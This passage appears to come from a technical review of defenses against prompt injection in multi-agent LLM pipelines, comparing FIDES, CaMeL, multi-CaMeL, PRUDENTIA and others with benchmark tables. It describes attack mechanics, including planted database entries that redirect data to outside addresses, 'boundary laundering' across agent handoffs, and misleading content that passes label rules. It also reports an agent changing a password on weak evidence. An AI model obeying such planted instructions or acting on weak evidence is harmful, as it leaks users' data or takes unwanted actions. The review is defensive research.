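When the next step depends on what the hidden text contains, Costa and colleagues propose limiting the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list, which leaves little room for an attacker's instruction. An agent could learn that an email requests a meeting, then pass the extracted details to the calendar without reading them. The attacker could still choose the meeting details, but could not make the agent forward the user's mail. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature.

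Those tests used GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The completion rates below are simple averages over its four kinds of work.

| Set-up | Successful injections | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with the rules off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with the rules on | 0 | 50% |

Hiding the text stopped most attacks, but only the rules stopped all of them. With the rules off, the planner could open a hidden text and continue as usual.

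Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent when both were under the same rules. Its completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than that of an unprotected agent. Using o1, a stronger reasoning model, doubled the lead under the rules to 16 points. Part of the gap with the unprotected agent is hard to avoid with any model, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent.

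The count of zero successful attacks against the full FIDES design excludes three that AgentDojo counted as successful. Costa and colleagues removed them after inspecting them by hand. Some attacks that they removed from the benchmark's counts did what the attacker wanted but broke no rule, for example by sending a Slack message without a link. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, which is a weaker claim than saying no attack had any effect.

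### Reducing the loss

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to other set-ups, whereas Kolluri and colleagues put the performance loss from such designs at up to 30% on AgentDojo. They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because, in real use, an unprotected agent would ask a person to approve its risky actions, and its completion rate doesn't reflect those interruptions. Labels can show which actions don't need approval.

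The agent PRUDENTIA adds three things to FIDES. It gives the planner the labels and rules, so that the planner can look for a plan that complies. It requires the planner to justify opening a hidden text. It lets the planner ask the user to endorse a text, which relabels the text as trusted.

With the model o3-mini and no human approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every risky action. With o4-mini and approvals allowed, PRUDENTIA and FIDES completed roughly the same number of tasks, but PRUDENTIA needed 19 approvals over all completed tasks and FIDES needed 37.

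Endorsement saves the most effort when one text leads to many actions. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a user who overlooks one planted job among the ten authorises it too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would stop every malicious action they were shown. That assumption looks too optimistic, because the paid testers in Anthropic's study rarely refused a clearly dangerous command.

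In a second test, on simulated websites, attacks diverted an ordinary agent between 14.6% and 61.1% of the time, depending on the model and site. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent and needed no approvals. The tasks were well suited to hiding text from the planner, because the user wanted only to post a comment or upvote a post, and the planner could do either without reading what other people had written.

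### When the label stops at the handoff

These designs were built for one agent, and putting CaMeL on every agent in a team doesn't protect the team. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a pipeline much like the salary example. An orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent each ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the pipeline to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, and a planted database entry contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

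The database agent and the orchestrator followed the same plans they would have followed without the attack. The orchestrator then inserted the summary into its instruction to the notification agent. That agent treated the instruction as a trusted request from its user, so its planner read the planted text and added an email to the outside address. Each agent's own guarantee held, yet the attack succeeded. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

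They also prove that the problem is general for teams in which one agent calls others as tools. If any tool returns untrusted data and an agent can put a tool's result into an instruction, some user request will let that data shape another agent's plan.

Applying CaMeL to each agent still stops attacks that must change the plan of the agent that reads the data. It blocked the OMNI-LEAK attack in all five trials because that attack must make the database agent query a private table. In the salary request, it would probably prevent the extra query for staff records but might still let the averages go to the outside address.

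The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each handoff into a written instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and data, which the planner can refer to by name but can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps the labels on the data as the data passes between agents. The orchestrator would have to tell the mail agent to send "the provided content" to Maria, with the summary in the data part.

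Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Each figure is the attack success rate over 949 attempts.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

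The measured gain of multi-CaMeL over ordinary CaMeL comes from about nine attacks out of 4,745. The hand-built attack and the proof are better reasons to use it, because the benchmark's attacks were not designed to exploit handoffs. The table also shows that a standard benchmark can measure little of the protection a defense adds to the newest models, because they resist most of its attacks without one.

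The drop in task completion was larger than the remaining risk in this test might seem to justify. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL on each agent lowered completion by an average of 21.6 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the total drop was about 14 points. Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Sometimes a subagent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, which the orchestrator's program then used.

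None of these runs used rules about who may read what, so they tested only half of CaMeL's protection. Multi-CaMeL covers only teams in which each agent takes instructions from a single parent. It doesn't yet cover agents that share a memory, so the note the orchestrator saves for next month would need its labels stored with it.

### Narrower tools and fixed routes

A builder can limit an agent's permissions without tracking labels, most simply by keeping unneeded data out of reach. If the query tool can return only departmental averages, the planted comment never enters the pipeline and there are no staff records to steal. Permissions have to fit the task as well as the user, because an attack like OMNI-LEAK can stay dormant until a privileged user asks a question.

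Progent, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, is one example. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe its approach as fine-grained privilege enforcement. In the salary pipeline, rules of this kind could let the mail agent do nothing except send one message to the address in the user's request. That would stop the planted instruction from adding a recipient, but someone would have to derive a new rule from each request.

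ControlValve, by Jha and colleagues (2026), limits the order in which a team of agents can take steps. Kachuee and colleagues group it with defences that use a graph of permitted steps. A simple version for the salary pipeline would let the database agent report only to the orchestrator, and would let only the orchestrator brief the mail agent.

Limits on routes alone would not stop the salary attack, because it takes the same route as a normal report, from the database agent to the orchestrator to the mail agent. MAS-Guard's fixed rules did little for the same reason, and limiting tools by role had only a modest effect on such attacks in Paul and Nandy's tests. A mail agent needs permission to send mail, which is enough for the attack to work unless a rule also controls the recipient and the contents.

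### FIDES in an independent test

Kachuee and colleagues, who didn't design FIDES, tested it in their comparison of safeguards. The table shows attack success with GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent.

| Test | No guard | FIDES | MAS-Guard, all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | 24.0% | 1.2% | 11.0% |
| AgentLeak | 23.1% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| OverThink | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OMNI-LEAK, reconstructed | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
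| TAMAS | 7.6% | 8.5% | 2.5% |
| Agent Security Bench | 44.6% | 39.3% | 13.2% |
| Overall | 27.1% | 8.2% | 4.8% |

FIDES did best on ACIArena and AgentLeak, where hostile or private text passes between agents. Most filters did badly on these two tests. The pattern held with the other two agent models, where FIDES let through 1.3% and 1.0% of ACIArena attacks.

FIDES probably did poorly on Agent Security Bench because some of the attacks arrive in the user's own message, which FIDES treats as trusted. In one case, a user's request for a summary of quantum computing research contained an added instruction to call a tool for stealing a researcher's identity. FIDES let the call through, while MAS-Guard blocked the message before any tool ran. Kachuee and colleagues don't break down the 39.3% by entry point, so other weaknesses may have contributed.

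They also built their own version of FIDES. They describe the hidden values and the quarantined model but no rule that checks labels before a tool call. Costa and colleagues found that attacks got through without such rules, so the full design might have done better. But the rebuilt planner could see only yes-or-no answers or choices from a list, which is stricter than the version Costa and colleagues tested.

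FIDES lowered the completion of harmless tasks from 50.0% to 43.3%, below the 47.9% minimum that Kachuee and colleagues had set. Nearly six of those 6.7 points came from the OverThink test, where the share of correct answers fell from 81.3% to 49.1%. The agent there answers questions from a document it has retrieved, but FIDES keeps the planner from reading the document. On the four tests with several agents, the loss was small. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to the loss in a particular pipeline, which depends on how often the planner has to read untrusted text to do its job.

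### Attacks that the limits leave alone

The Agent Security Bench result shows that limits on data and permissions don't cover harmful requests from the user. Kolluri and colleagues exclude such requests from their guarantee, along with malicious instructions in a tool's description. A pipeline open to the public still needs a check on user requests.

These limits also leave a gap for misleading content, which can do harm without changing any action. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email instructing the quarantined model to write an empty summary. In the salary request, a planted comment might persuade that model to report a false average. The email would still go to Maria as planned and pass every label rule. A stricter rule could require trusted content as well as a trusted recipient, but it would block any email that summarises untrusted text.

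An agent can also do damage without exceeding its permissions. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked for a password change if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The agent judged by the amount alone, without opening the hidden description, and changed the password. This broke no rule and happened to count as a success, but an agent could make a harmful decision on equally weak evidence. Anthropic's auto mode is meant to catch overeager actions, which are often of this kind.

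### What has to be trusted

The guarantee depends on the component that enforces it. In He and Yu's system, a central policy check approves every change to a cloud service. They state that their safety argument assumes all changes go through that check. An agent that can open its own network connection or schedule a job breaks this assumption. The enforcing component can also have faults. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter, which multi-CaMeL extends, can leave a value labelled as trusted even though the value depends indirectly on untrusted data.

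Even a component that works correctly may not stop every leak. FIDES controls direct copying of data, but an observer who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer private information. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because blocking it would rule out most useful work after an agent had read anything confidential.

The policy must also match what the owner wants. If it lets the personnel office receive staff records, an attack that sends them there without the owner's request might not break any rule. Microsoft (2026) offers FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, so builders do not have to write the tracking software themselves. They still have to decide which actions are risky and who may read which data.

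Labels are probably the easiest part to get wrong. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Someone building a real system has no such list and has to predict where attackers can write. Costa and colleagues give a corporate database as an example of a trusted source. In the salary pipeline, the planted comment sits in the company's database, so it would count as trusted and the scheme would fail.

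A builder could recover lost tasks by relabeling a document as trusted after an injection classifier has passed it. Costa and colleagues mention this option and warn that it can weaken the guarantee. If an attacker got a document past the classifier, every later step would treat it as trusted.
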